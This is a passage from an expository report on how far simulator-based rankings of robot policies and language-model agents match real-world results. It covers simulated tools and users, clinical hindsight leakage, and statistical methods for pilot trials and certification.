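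The results from Ranawaka and colleagues support this. Their seven tasks contain 45 pairs of policies with different real scores. They tested the same policies in PolaRiS, an earlier simulator whose users normally fine-tune policies briefly on simulated data. They skipped that step so that the policies would be unadapted in both systems. The table, calculated from their success rates, shows how many pairs were in the right order.

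| Lead in the simulator | SimFoundry | PolaRiS, without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points or more | 25 of 25 | 7 of 12 |
| 4 to 16 points | 14 of 15 | 12 of 19 |
| None | 5 ties | 14 ties |

In SimFoundry, every large lead in simulation matched the real ranking. Each policy appears in several pairs, so this is less evidence than 25 separate tests would provide, but a developer could still reasonably have used these leads to eliminate the weaker policies.

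In PolaRiS, policies with large leads in simulation also did better on the robot little more than half the time. In the worst case, the cup task, GR00T N1.6 came first in simulation with 76%, 40 points ahead of π0.5, but came last on the robot, with 68% against 100%. PolaRiS might have done better with the fine-tuning it was designed for, but a lead of a given size is clearly not equally reliable across simulators. In Nishizawa and colleagues' one reversal, too, a 36-point lead in simulation corresponded to a 5-point deficit on the robot.

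Large leads in SimFoundry were also misleading when one of the policies had trained there. The policies compared so far had learned from real data. In another experiment, Ranawaka and colleagues trained versions of π0 and π0.5 on simulated demonstrations and compared them with versions trained on real ones.

| Policy and task | Simulator: trained on simulated data | Simulator: trained on real data | Robot: trained on simulated data | Robot: trained on real data |
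|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, stack dishes | 92% | 34% | 96% | 100% |
| π0, store marker | 16% | 4% | 4% | 48% |
| π0, throw away trash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| π0.5, stack dishes | 88% | 64% | 96% | 100% |
| π0.5, store marker | 60% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| π0.5, throw away trash | 48% | 4% | 20% | 48% |

The version trained on simulated data led in five of the six simulated comparisons and tied in the other, but it lost all six on the robot. Two of those losses were by only 4 points and may be chance, while the other four were by 20 to 44 points. With π0.5 and the marker, it led 60% to 20% in simulation but trailed by 40 points on the robot.

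This is compatible with the finding that a little fine-tuning in REALM improved its rankings. Every policy in REALM received the same fine-tuning, so much of the gain was probably common to all of them and cancelled out when they were ranked. In SimFoundry, only one policy in each pair had trained in the simulator, and its advantage there didn't carry over to the robot.

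## Do language-model agents change places when test conditions change?

A language-model agent reads an instruction, calls a tool such as a search function or a booking system, reads the reply and decides what to do next. Its simulator has to supply whatever the agent interacts with, which may be a customer, a hospital's bed register, a website or a whole workplace. Programmers can write such a simulator by hand, as they do for robots, but several recent tests use a second language model as the simulator.

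*OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to build 382 tasks from 100 kinds of professional work that have no public test environment, including emergency triage and customs processing. Before each task, the simulating model receives a set of rules, a list of tools, the starting state and notes on what each part of that state means. When the agent calls a tool, the model writes the reply. No database records what has changed, so the model has to work out the current state from the conversation. At the end, an automated checker compares the record of the task with a list of requirements.

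A language model fills gaps in its instructions differently each time. *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) describes a simulation in which an agent manages two workers who assemble desk lamps in Cairo. In one early trial, the simulating model decided that the workers couldn't find the delivery address without the internet, so 14 finished lamps never arrived. In another trial, the workers found the address easily. Running more trials averages out such accidents, but a mistake that the model makes every time still hurts the agents whose plans depend on the fact it gets wrong.

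### Replacing the simulating model

Hu and colleagues tested eight agents with three simulating models to see how much that choice matters. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

| Agent | Gemini Flash as simulator | Qwen 3.5 Plus as simulator | GPT-5.2 as simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6 | 74.3 | 42.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 68.6 | 28.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 33.5 |
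| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9 | 61.8 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6 | 65.2 | 29.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1 | 52.4 | 23.0 |
| GLM-5 | 62.6 | 64.1 | 23.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9 | 54.7 | 25.4 |

GPT-5.2 was the best agent with all three simulators. The Gemini Flash and Qwen simulators put 24 of the 28 pairs of agents in the same order. Hu and colleagues conclude that rankings are reliable when the simulator is capable enough. They say the other four pairs were agents in the middle of the ranking with small gaps between them.

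That description doesn't fit all four agents. Kimi led MiniMax, the lowest-ranked agent, by 10.2 points with Gemini Flash but trailed it by 2.3 with Qwen. Kimi also went from 1.5 points ahead of GLM-5 to 11.7 behind. With 382 tasks, the usual margin of error for a difference between two agents is at most about 7 points, so luck probably doesn't explain the 11.7-point deficit.

Hu and colleagues regard GPT-5.2 as a poor simulator because the agents averaged only 29.3% with it, compared with 67.9% with Gemini Flash. By the figures in the table, GPT-5.2 agrees with Gemini Flash on 21 pairs, with one tie, and with the Qwen simulator on 23. Gemini Flash and Qwen, the two supposedly sound simulators, agree with each other on 24, so the agreement rate does little to separate a good simulator from a bad one.

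The table shows no sign that an agent does better when its own model simulates the tools. Qwen 3.5 Plus fell from fourth place to sixth when it also simulated the tools, and GPT-5.2 came first with every simulator. The low scores with GPT-5.2 as simulator may partly reflect how the researchers made the tasks. They generated the tasks with Gemini Flash and kept only those that an agent could sometimes solve when Gemini Flash was the simulator. Some of those tasks may be impossible with another simulator.

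### Invented and omitted facts

Hu and colleagues trace three failures to the GPT-5.2 simulator, all with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent. In the first, the agent had to discharge a patient and move another into the vacated room. The simulator invented two extra empty rooms, and the agent used one of them. In the second, the agent had to hand an urgent ticket to a database specialist, but the simulator's staff list omitted the only suitable person. In the third, the simulator refused a product return because the 30-day return period had expired, although the task's rules didn't include that check.

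The researchers write that the agent's strategy was correct in all three cases, but their own records leave room for doubt. In the first, the instruction named the vacated room, so the agent made a mistake, though the invented rooms gave it the chance to. In the second, the agent asked for staff at level 3 or above, which excluded the missing specialist, who was at level 2. With Gemini Flash, it asked for level 2 or above and found him. In the third, the simulator broke the rules of the test, but a real shop might well refuse the return, so the simulator may have behaved more like the real system.

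These are only three examples, and simulator errors may still explain most of the fall in scores. But the examples show how an error can affect agents unequally. When extra rooms appear, an agent that takes the first empty room fails, while an agent that always follows the instruction to use the vacated room is unaffected.

### Simulators that agree with each other

Two simulators can also agree because they share a mistake. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, checked simulated results against a real home with smart lights and a camera. In 240 trials, a fixed plan switched a light and then checked the result after a set delay, in some cases a fraction of a second. The simulator passed every trial. On the real lights, the answer depended on what the researchers counted as success:

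| Requirement | Real failures in 240 simulated passes |
|---|---|
| The light is in the right state once it has settled | 0 |
| The software reports the right state at the time of the check | 20 |
| The camera sees the right state at the time of the check | 42 |

In a typical failure, a light was still on a tenth of a second after the command to turn it off. The delay hardly matters for a lamp, but it could matter if the agent's next step relied on the change.

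The researchers then ran stored trials through a second simulator, built by a different group. It could judge 120 of them at the moment of the check, and its verdict matched the first simulator's every time. The camera contradicted both simulators in 21 of those trials, so their agreement gave developers no independent confirmation of the first simulator's verdicts.

Zhan and colleagues didn't compare the rankings of agents, so their results don't show a reversal. The failure rates also depend on the site. At two other sites, with different devices, the software never reported a wrong state, apparently because those devices confirm a change before the software records it. Still, the same reasoning applies to rankings. Two of Hu and colleagues' simulators agree on the order of the 24 pairs, but both could be wrong about some of them, and only trials in real workplaces would show whether they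 are.

### Tools that fail without warning

Hu and colleagues also made the simulated tools less reliable. This made them more realistic, since real services time out or return incomplete data, and it needed only an extra instruction to the simulating model. Some faults were explicit, such as an error message, and others were silent, such as a list with most of its entries missing. Either way, the agent could get the correct reply by asking again. By default, each task had two faults, and each fault affected two tool calls in a row.

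Silent faults did the most harm, because the agent had to notice the problem on its own. The last column of the table shows each agent's worst score under three kinds of fault (explicit, silent and mixed) divided by its score without faults.

| Agent | No faults (%) | Silent faults (%) | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6 | 70.4 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 63.1 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 53.9 | 0.75 |
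| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9 | 51.6 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6 | 56.0 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.4 | 45.0 | 0.70 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1 | 40.6 | 0.63 |
| GLM-5 | 62.6 | 52.6 | 0.76 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9 | 47.1 | 0.87 |

The top two agents kept their places, but 7 of the 36 pairs of agents switched order. The largest change was between Kimi and MiniMax, where Kimi led by 10.2 points without faults and trailed by 6.5 points with silent faults.

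How often tools fail where the agent will work determines which ranking is closer to the real one. If some tasks have silent faults like these and the rest have none, Kimi completes more tasks overall unless more than about 61% are faulty. Hu and colleagues chose the number of faults rather than measuring it in real services, so their faulty condition isn't necessarily the more realistic one.

### Simulated users

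Other tests simulate the person who gives the agent its instructions. Agents may rank differently with a patient user than with a demanding one, which would be similar to the earlier finding that rankings depend on opponents.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded sessions in which real people asked an agent to make something, such as a web app or a game. A language model writes a profile of each person's goal, requirements and writing style. Another model then plays that person with a new agent, starting from the same opening message, and decides when to complain, ask for changes or stop.

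The researchers rank agents by these reactions. A judge model labels the user's messages, and each agent's score is

satisfaction = (acceptances + stops − corrections − rejections) / (all labelled reactions)

They compare the resulting ranking with a reference ranking using Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement. If there are no ties, it is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

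To test whether such measures detect a bad simulator, they damaged the simulated users in ten ways. In one, they told the simulated users to favour a chosen agent by excusing its errors, accepting imperfect work and giving warmer feedback. This lowered tau by only 0.04 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.08.

That small number can hide a serious problem. Nine agents form 36 pairs, and each reversed pair lowers tau by about 0.056. If favouritism moved the second-best agent into first place and changed nothing else, tau would fall by only that amount, but a developer who chose the top-ranked agent would deploy the wrong one. Zhou and colleagues report that the favoured agents' scores and ranks shifted, and that three earlier methods of checking user simulators failed to detect the favouritism.

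Their own method detected the bias by measuring agreement with the reference ranking. This measure almost always separated biased from unbiased results when the simulated users favoured an agent in all of its sessions, but it did little better than chance when they favoured the agent in only 10% of them. A developer who already has a trustworthy ranking of the same agents has less need of a simulator, so the method is more useful for checking a simulator on known agents before using it on new ones.

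A simulated user can also be unfair without being told to favour anyone. If the person in the original session was annoyed with a poor agent, the profile may describe the annoyance as part of the person's character, and the simulated user then keeps complaining even when the agent is good. When the researchers deliberately introduced this fault, tau fell by 0.06.

Undamaged simulators also missed real differences between agents. One simulated user asked two agents for a video channel package with a logo and a banner. One agent delivered the image files, and the other only wrote prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results perfect. Another simulated user, playing someone with no technical background, told the agent which line of code to fix. Such help could narrow the gap between weak and strong agents, because it probably benefits weak agents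 more. A strong agent would have found the error itself.

### Simulated users compared with real ones

Zhou and colleagues also compared six user simulators with real people. They replayed 351 sessions with each simulator, ranked nine agents by the simulated reactions, and compared that ranking with one based on about 1,000 separate real sessions per agent. They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its users resembled real users as a group, and on how well each simulated user kept to the goal, requirements and style of the person it represented.

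The best agreement, a tau of 0.67 (30 of the 36 pairs in the right order), came from an existing simulator, SimulatorArena, run with a small OpenAI model. The researchers' own simulator, run with Claude Sonnet 5, resembled real users more closely, scoring 87 against 79 for group behaviour and 83 against 74 for individual sessions. But its tau was only 0.44 (26 of 36 pairs). The more lifelike of these two simulators was worse at ranking agents, much as the navigation robots' simulator predicted real results less well after its developers added movement error.

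Two simulators are too few to establish a general rule, and four pairs out of 36 is a modest difference. The same judge model also labelled both the real and the simulated reactions, so its errors could make the two rankings look more alike than they are. Zhou and colleagues don't report whether the simulators put the right agent first.

### Hindsight in medical tests

Another concern is that a simulated patient's examination results might reveal the diagnosis. Tests of diagnostic agents usually start from old hospital records. The agent reads a short description of the patient, orders examinations and names a diagnosis. If the real patient never had an examination the agent orders, a simulator generates the result, often with access to the whole record, including the final diagnosis.

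Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, looked for such changes in ranking using records of 27,489 emergency admissions. Before each main test, they wrote down the hypothesis and the rule for deciding it, which makes it harder to pick a favourable result afterwards. They registered these tests one at a time, each after seeing the previous result, and labelled their other analyses exploratory.

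None of the five registered tests found that the simulators leaked the diagnosis into the laboratory results. In four of them, a classifier trained on real records tried to recover the diagnosis from the simulated results. It succeeded less often than with real results, and telling the simulator the diagnosis raised the classifier's accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. The fifth test gave the results to an agent and was inconclusive because the agent hardly used them. It named the right diagnosis in 20.7% of cases with real results and 19.6% with none.

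Changing the description of the patient had the largest effect. A sixth registered test compared a summary with the patient's main complaint and found no difference, but its measure turned out to be unsuitable. In a later exploratory analysis, four language models diagnosed 25.4% of cases correctly from information recorded on arrival and 39.7% from the kind of summary these tests use, which a model writes from notes made after the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues then registered a replication on other patients and found a gap of 11.1 points. Removing the names of diseases from the text didn't close the gap. Some of the gap may be legitimate, because a doctor could have learned the same details by questioning the patient on arrival, and the records contain no notes from that conversation.

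The evidence on whether the inflated scores also changed the ranking is exploratory. Six agents read both versions of 1,053 cases and could order examinations, which returned real results.

| Agent | Correct from later summary (%) | Correct from arrival information (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 44.6 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 41.2 | 33.0 |
| Phi-4 | 40.5 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38.5 | 29.9 |
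| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 24.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.4 | 22.5 |

Every agent did better with the summary, by 4.9 to 8.6 points, but only one of the 15 pairs changed order. Phi-4 trailed the 32B version of Qwen2.5 by 0.7 points with the summary and led it by 2.6 without it. Most of the gain was common to all six agents, so it had little effect on their ranking. The scores therefore predict bedside performance poorly, but the ranking hardly depends on which text the agents read.

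Another exploratory analysis suggests that simulated laboratory results could favour agents that rely on them after all. In 175 cases of conditions that doctors usually diagnose from laboratory tests, the 32B agent did use the results. Its top five guesses included the right diagnosis 8 percentage points more often with results from a simulator that had been given the diagnosis than with real results. The 14B agent, which made little use of the results, showed no such benefit. But the two agents worked with different simulators, the sample is small, and Zhu and colleagues didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

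### Managing two workers in Cairo

The lamp simulation began with a real trial. In October 2026, Ahmed and Khalil had GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, direct two people in Cairo by chat for five shifts. It had 7,000 Egyptian pounds to build as many USB desk lamps as it could, and it built two. One of its mistakes was buying only one of the five suitable stands in a shop.

Ahmed and Khalil then simulated the first two shifts. A language model played the workers, the shops and the city, using a file of facts taken from the real chats. Each of five versions of the city had its own random values for things the workers never observed, such as the stock of other shops. A separate program tracked time and money and introduced worker mistakes at random, at about the rates seen in the real trial. They tested Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, with and without a one-page note on where to buy parts and who could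 wire them.

| Average lamps delivered | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the note | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| With the note | 9.2 | 4.6 |

A one-page note of advice reversed the order, but Opus's lead without the note is less certain than Sol's lead with it. Sol's average without the note comes from only five trials, and its 95% interval of 0 to 2.6 includes Opus's 2.2. In earlier versions of the simulator, Sol averaged up to 2.4. The two may therefore be equally good without the note. With it, Sol delivered more lamps than Opus in every version of the city.

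Sol's large lead may reflect the note more than the agents. Ahmed and Khalil revised the note while testing Sol, and added advice about Sol's mistakes. Opus usually failed because it bought too few stands. The note includes a warning that stands are scarce but no advice on where to find more. Sol also played the city and graded the results, and the two agents ran in different software.

The simulator may be less accurate for Opus, too. Its facts are best supported for the 23 businesses that Sol or the workers dealt with in the real trial. Opus spent more of its time with other businesses, for which the simulator relied on random values. The simulation lemma implies that an error matters in proportion to how often an agent encounters it.

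One known error favours the plan in the note. The real technicians missed three of five promised times, but the simulated technicians who wired the lamps kept all 20 of theirs. Ahmed and Khalil estimate that realistic delays would mean 0.04 to about 2.3 fewer lamps per trial with the note, depending on how long each delay lasted. Even the larger figure is only half of Sol's lead, though it may be too low because it ignores lamps beyond the ninth.

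Ahmed and Khalil write that they have no evidence that scores in the simulation predict how an agent would do with real workers. In the single real attempt, Sol had no finished lamp after the first two shifts, which is roughly consistent with its simulated average. But Opus never managed the real workers, so there is no real ranking to compare with either row of the table.

### Scoring rules that change the order

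The ranking of two agents can also depend on how a test scores them. On Hu and colleagues' robustness score, MiniMax ties for first place with 0.87, although it completed the fewest tasks when the tools worked. GPT-5.2 scores 0.84 but completed far more tasks than MiniMax under every kind of fault. The score measures how much of its normal performance an agent keeps when tools fail, so an agent that completes few tasks to begin with can still score well. Completion rates are a better comparison for a developer who wants the most work done.

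The timing of scoring also matters. Zhan and colleagues cite an earlier smart-home test in which waiting three seconds before checking the lights raised one agent's success rate from 44% to 62%. In their own trials, one agent finished so quickly that the software still showed the old state in all 32 of its runs. Another took an extra turn before finishing, and by then the software had updated. Checking the state as soon as each agent finishes would favour the slower agent, even if both had sent the same command.

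## How much should a simulator ranking count when choosing an agent to deploy?

A developer who has ranked ten agents in a simulator can deploy the winner or pay for real trials first. The better choice depends on how well the simulated scores predict real ones and how many real trials the developer can afford.

### From a correlation to the odds

Suppose simulated and real scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. If someone draws two agents at random, the simulator ranks them correctly with probability

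P(right order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where the arcsine is in radians. The formula follows from Greiner's relation of 1909, which *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) gives as τ = (2/π) × arcsin(r). Here τ is Kendall's tau, so a pair is in the right order with probability (1 + τ)/2.

With no correlation, the formula gives a 50% chance of ranking a pair of agents correctly. For the Habitat success rates, the original correlation of 0.18 gives 56% and the improved correlation of 0.844 gives 82%, so even the improved simulator would rank nearly one pair in five in the wrong order.

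The path scores from the same experiment allow a rough check of the formula, because Kadian and colleagues counted the reversals among their 36 pairs. With sliding on, the correlation was 0.603, for which the formula predicts 10.6 reversals, and they counted nine. With sliding off, the correlation was 0.875, for which the formula predicts 5.8, and they counted five.

A correlation measured on nine agents is uncertain. The usual 95% confidence interval around 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97, which corresponds to a probability between 63% and 92%.

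### Close leaders are harder to rank

Many randomly drawn pairs contain one good agent and one bad one, which makes them easy to rank. A developer usually has to choose among the leaders. If one agent leads another by d standard deviations of the simulated scores, the probability that it is also better in reality is

P(right order, given lead d) = Φ(d × r / √[2(1 − r²)])

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

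| Simulated lead, in standard deviations | r = 0.18 | r = 0.60 | r = 0.844 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 52% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 60% | 71% |
| 1 | 55% | 70% | 87% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 99% |

The top two of ten agents in a simulator ranking are about 0.54 standard deviations apart on average. With a correlation of 0.844 between simulator and real scores, an agent with a lead of that size is also better in the real system about 73% of the time, compared with 82% for the higher-ranked agent in a random pair.

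The bottom row supports using a good simulator to eliminate weak agents. Wang and colleagues make a similar claim for their learned simulator, although policies scored slightly higher in it than on the robot in three of four tasks. They argue that the simulator can still be used to select candidates despite this bias, because a policy that does substantially better in simulation is likely to do better in reality too. But at a correlation of 0.18, even an agent that leads by two standard deviations in the simulator is worse in reality 40% of the time.

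### Is a pilot worth the trials?

A pilot is a small set of real trials on a few promising agents. The following calculation compares it with deploying the simulated winner, under these assumptions:

- The developer has ten agents. Their real success rates are normally distributed with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.
- Simulated scores have a correlation of 0.70 with real success rates, a little below the 0.785 that *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* reports for REALM.
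- The developer can afford 75 real trials, or 25 for each of the top three agents. Luck then gives each measured success rate a standard error of about 10 points.
- The loss is the difference in real success rate between the best of the ten agents and the one deployed.

The best of ten agents is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so it succeeds about 73.1% of the time. The agent that ranks first in simulation is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean simulated score, but only 70% of that advantage carries over to reality. It succeeds about 66.2% of the time, an expected loss of 6.9 percentage points compared with choosing the best agent.

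If the developer instead pilots the top three and deploys the one with the most real successes, the expected success rate, calculated numerically, is 69.2%, a loss of 3.9 points. The 75 trials therefore raise the expected success rate by 3 points. They would take about seven and a half hours if each run took about six minutes, as it did for the Habitat robot. The pilot seems worthwhile for a robot that will attempt thousands of jobs, but perhaps not for one that will attempt fifty.

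The table adds two other ways of using the same trials, and two other correlations. All figures are expected losses in percentage points.

| How the developer chooses | r = 0.18 | r = 0.70 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated winner, without real trials | 18.9 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Top three, 25 trials each, most real successes | 9.8 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Top three, 25 trials each, real and simulated results combined | 9.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
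| All ten, 7 or 8 trials each, simulator ignored | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

If the correlation between simulated and real results is 0.70, the simulated winner is a better choice than the winner of a real test that spreads 75 trials over all ten agents, because seven or eight trials per agent are too few to identify the best one reliably. If the correlation is only 0.18, the simulator's shortlist often omits the best agents, so the developer should test all ten.

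With a correlation of 0.95, the simulator is more accurate than 25 real trials, so a pilot can make the choice worse. A developer who looks only at the real results will sometimes replace the better agent with one that had a few lucky runs.

Combining the two sources avoids this. At a correlation of 0.70, the typical error is 10.7 points for a simulator forecast and 10 points for a success rate measured over 25 trials, so the two should get nearly equal weight. Suppose the simulator forecasts 66% for agent A and 58% for agent B, and in the pilot A succeeds 16 times in 25 trials (64%) and B succeeds 17 times (68%). Weighting the pilot at 53% gives about 65% for A and 63% for B. The developer should still deploy A, even though B had one more success in the pilot.

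Even if a pilot with unlimited trials identified the best of the three shortlisted agents, the expected loss would be 1.6 points, because the best of all ten is sometimes not on the shortlist. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) gives an idea of how long a shortlist should be. Its method scores saved copies of a robot policy without running them, by comparing the actions they propose with recordings of successful runs. With 12 copies from each training run and a rank correlation of 0.83, the reported hit rate was 44% for the top copy, 75% for the top three and 95% for the top five. These tests measured success in a simulator, so the rates on physical robots could be lower.

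The calculation also assumes a normal distribution. If two or three agents have found a loophole in the simulator that the others missed, their simulated scores will be far too high, and they may fill the shortlist. The losses would then be larger than the table shows. A developer should therefore look for loopholes before choosing which agents to pilot.

### A procedure for choosing

1. **Check the arena for unfairness.** Put the same policy in every seat, as OverGrid did, and test whether equivalent positions produce equivalent results. Repair any fault before ranking the agents.

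2. **List the ways the simulator differs from the real system.** The list should cover what agents observe, how fast they can act, what happens on contact, who the opponents or users are, and how runs end and receive their scores. Some of these are cheap to measure directly.

3. **Rank the agents again under each plausible setting.** Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, recommend increasing the complexity of tasks and the disturbances systematically to find out how robust a policy is. If possible, include a simulator in which none of the agents trained. Leave out settings known to be false for the deployed system.

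4. **Discard leads that do not survive.** If A beats B under some plausible settings and loses under others, treat them as tied and keep both. An agent that trails by a wide margin under every setting can go. A lead that survives is still not proof, since all the settings may share an error.

5. **Pilot the surviving agents.** Decide on the number of trials beforehand, or use a statistical method that allows for stopping early. Combine the results with the simulated scores if earlier agents have shown how well those scores predict reality.

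6. **Measure predictivity again when either side changes.** Yang and colleagues also recommend quantifying how well simulated and real performance agree. A new version of the simulator, a game update, different hardware or a new kind of agent can make an old correlation useless.

The last step needs real results from some weaker agents as well as the leaders. If the correlation across all agents is 0.70, it is about 0.47 among agents that rank in the top three of ten, because their simulated scores are similar. A developer who pilots only the leaders will tend to underestimate how well the simulator separates good agents from bad ones.

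### Running the pilot

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recommend writing down exactly what counts as success before running real trials. Three of them once watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over while putting it down. Two counted the run as a failure and the third as a success.

They also recommend alternating between policies in one session, without telling the evaluator which policy is running, and starting every policy from the same positions. In their shirt-folding test, two policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. Both always succeeded from three of the five starting arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. A policy given more of the easy starts could have had a large lead for that reason alone.

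Dividing the trials equally is simple, but it wastes some on agents whose order is already clear. *AnyRank* moves trials towards pairs that are hard to separate, and limits the chance of any wrong ranking to a level chosen in advance, 10% in most of its tests. It can use simulated scores to plan the trials, but only real results decide the order. When the simulated scores had a correlation of just 0.05 with real results, the limit still held and the number of trials hardly changed. In a towel-folding test with a correlation of 0.89, using the scores only reduced the number of trials from 204 to 195.

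That saving looks small compared with the pilot calculation, where the simulator was very useful. The results differ because AnyRank has to establish the order of all the policies with high confidence from real trials, whereas a developer who deploys one agent only needs a good choice on average.

### What simulators do better

Simulators can repeat a test exactly, which Kress-Gazit and colleagues say is impossible with a physical robot. Developers can start every agent under the same conditions, change one setting at a time, and recreate a failure months later to see whether a new version avoids it. The comparisons of traffic models and tool failures would have been impractical on real roads or in real offices.

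Simulators also allow tests that would damage equipment or endanger people. Kadian and colleagues stopped a run after 40 collisions to protect their robot. A simulated run can continue after that many collisions, so developers can see what the robot would have done next. *WorldEval* (2025) proposes using a learned simulator to detect unsafe behaviour before a real test, and gives the example of a robot that unexpectedly raised both arms.

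Simulator testing is most useful when there are many candidates. A developer with 200 saved policies can't try them all on a robot, but can reject those that never complete the task in simulation. The main risk is rejecting a policy that fails in simulation only because the images look unfamiliar. Testing a few rejected policies on the robot would show how often this happens.

### Real trials can mislead too

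Most comparisons on real systems use few trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) puts the usual number in robot manipulation at 10 to 60, and notes that researchers often don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 state how many trials a reported success rate is based on. Of the 98 that define success, no two use the same definition.

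Larger tests may not settle the order either. AnyRank's analysis of seven robot policies used 5,106 real evaluations and still couldn't separate the best five, whose average progress scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.46. If thousands of trials can't separate two agents, a developer who picks the worse one will probably lose little performance on the tasks tested.

Real results also go out of date. Kress-Gazit and colleagues retested one of their shirt-folding policies after their lab was reorganised. From the same four starting arrangements, the policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs before the reorganisation and succeeded in none of eight afterwards. If its true success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about 0.02%. They had not retrained the policy, so something in the room had probably changed.

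Like a simulation, a lab trial only approximates deployment, though usually more closely. An old ranking from real trials in a different room may be worse evidence than a new simulated ranking, and a developer can check this only by repeating some of the real trials.

### Is the best agent good enough?

A correct ranking identifies the better of two agents, but both may be unfit for the job. In the pilot example, the best of the ten agents succeeds about 73% of the time. If the job requires a 90% success rate, the chance that any of the ten qualifies is only about 4%, however accurately the simulator ranks them.

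Certifying an agent means showing that its performance meets a fixed standard under stated conditions. A simulator error that shifts every agent's score equally doesn't affect their ranking, but it can change whether an agent appears to meet the standard.

The trials used to choose an agent shouldn't be the only ones used to certify it, because of the optimizer's curse. In the example with a correlation of 0.70, the measured success rate of the agent with the most successes in the pilot is on average about 5 points above its true rate. Fresh trials on the chosen agent remove this bias.

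Simulation can still reduce the number of real trials needed. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimate one policy's real performance by testing it in many simulated settings and trying some of the same settings for real:

estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired settings

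If the policy averages 70% in simulation, and its real scores are 8 points lower than its simulated ones in the paired settings, the estimated real score is 62%. The estimate can still be good when the simulator is badly biased, because subtracting the 8-point gap corrects the bias.

The method helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores vary equally, their correlation must be above 0.5. This correlation is measured across settings for a single policy, so a simulator that ranks policies well may still correlate too weakly for the method to help. With 60 real objects, 700 additional simulated ones and a correlation of 0.72, Badithela and colleagues narrowed a 90% confidence interval from 18.7 to 16 points. Without the simulator, they would have needed over 25% more real testing to achieve this. In another experiment,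 the correlation was −0.05 and simulation gave no benefit.

An interval 16 points wide may be enough for a robot that sorts toys, but safety standards usually concern rare failures, and showing that a failure is rare takes far more evidence. If an agent completes 25 real trials without a dangerous failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

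Success rates can also leave out the failures that matter most. In a pancake-flipping test, Kress-Gazit and colleagues recorded collisions separately from success. One policy succeeded in 11 of 17 runs and hit something in two of them, while another succeeded in 15 of 18 without a collision. The more successful policy also had fewer collisions, but 18 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of 15%.
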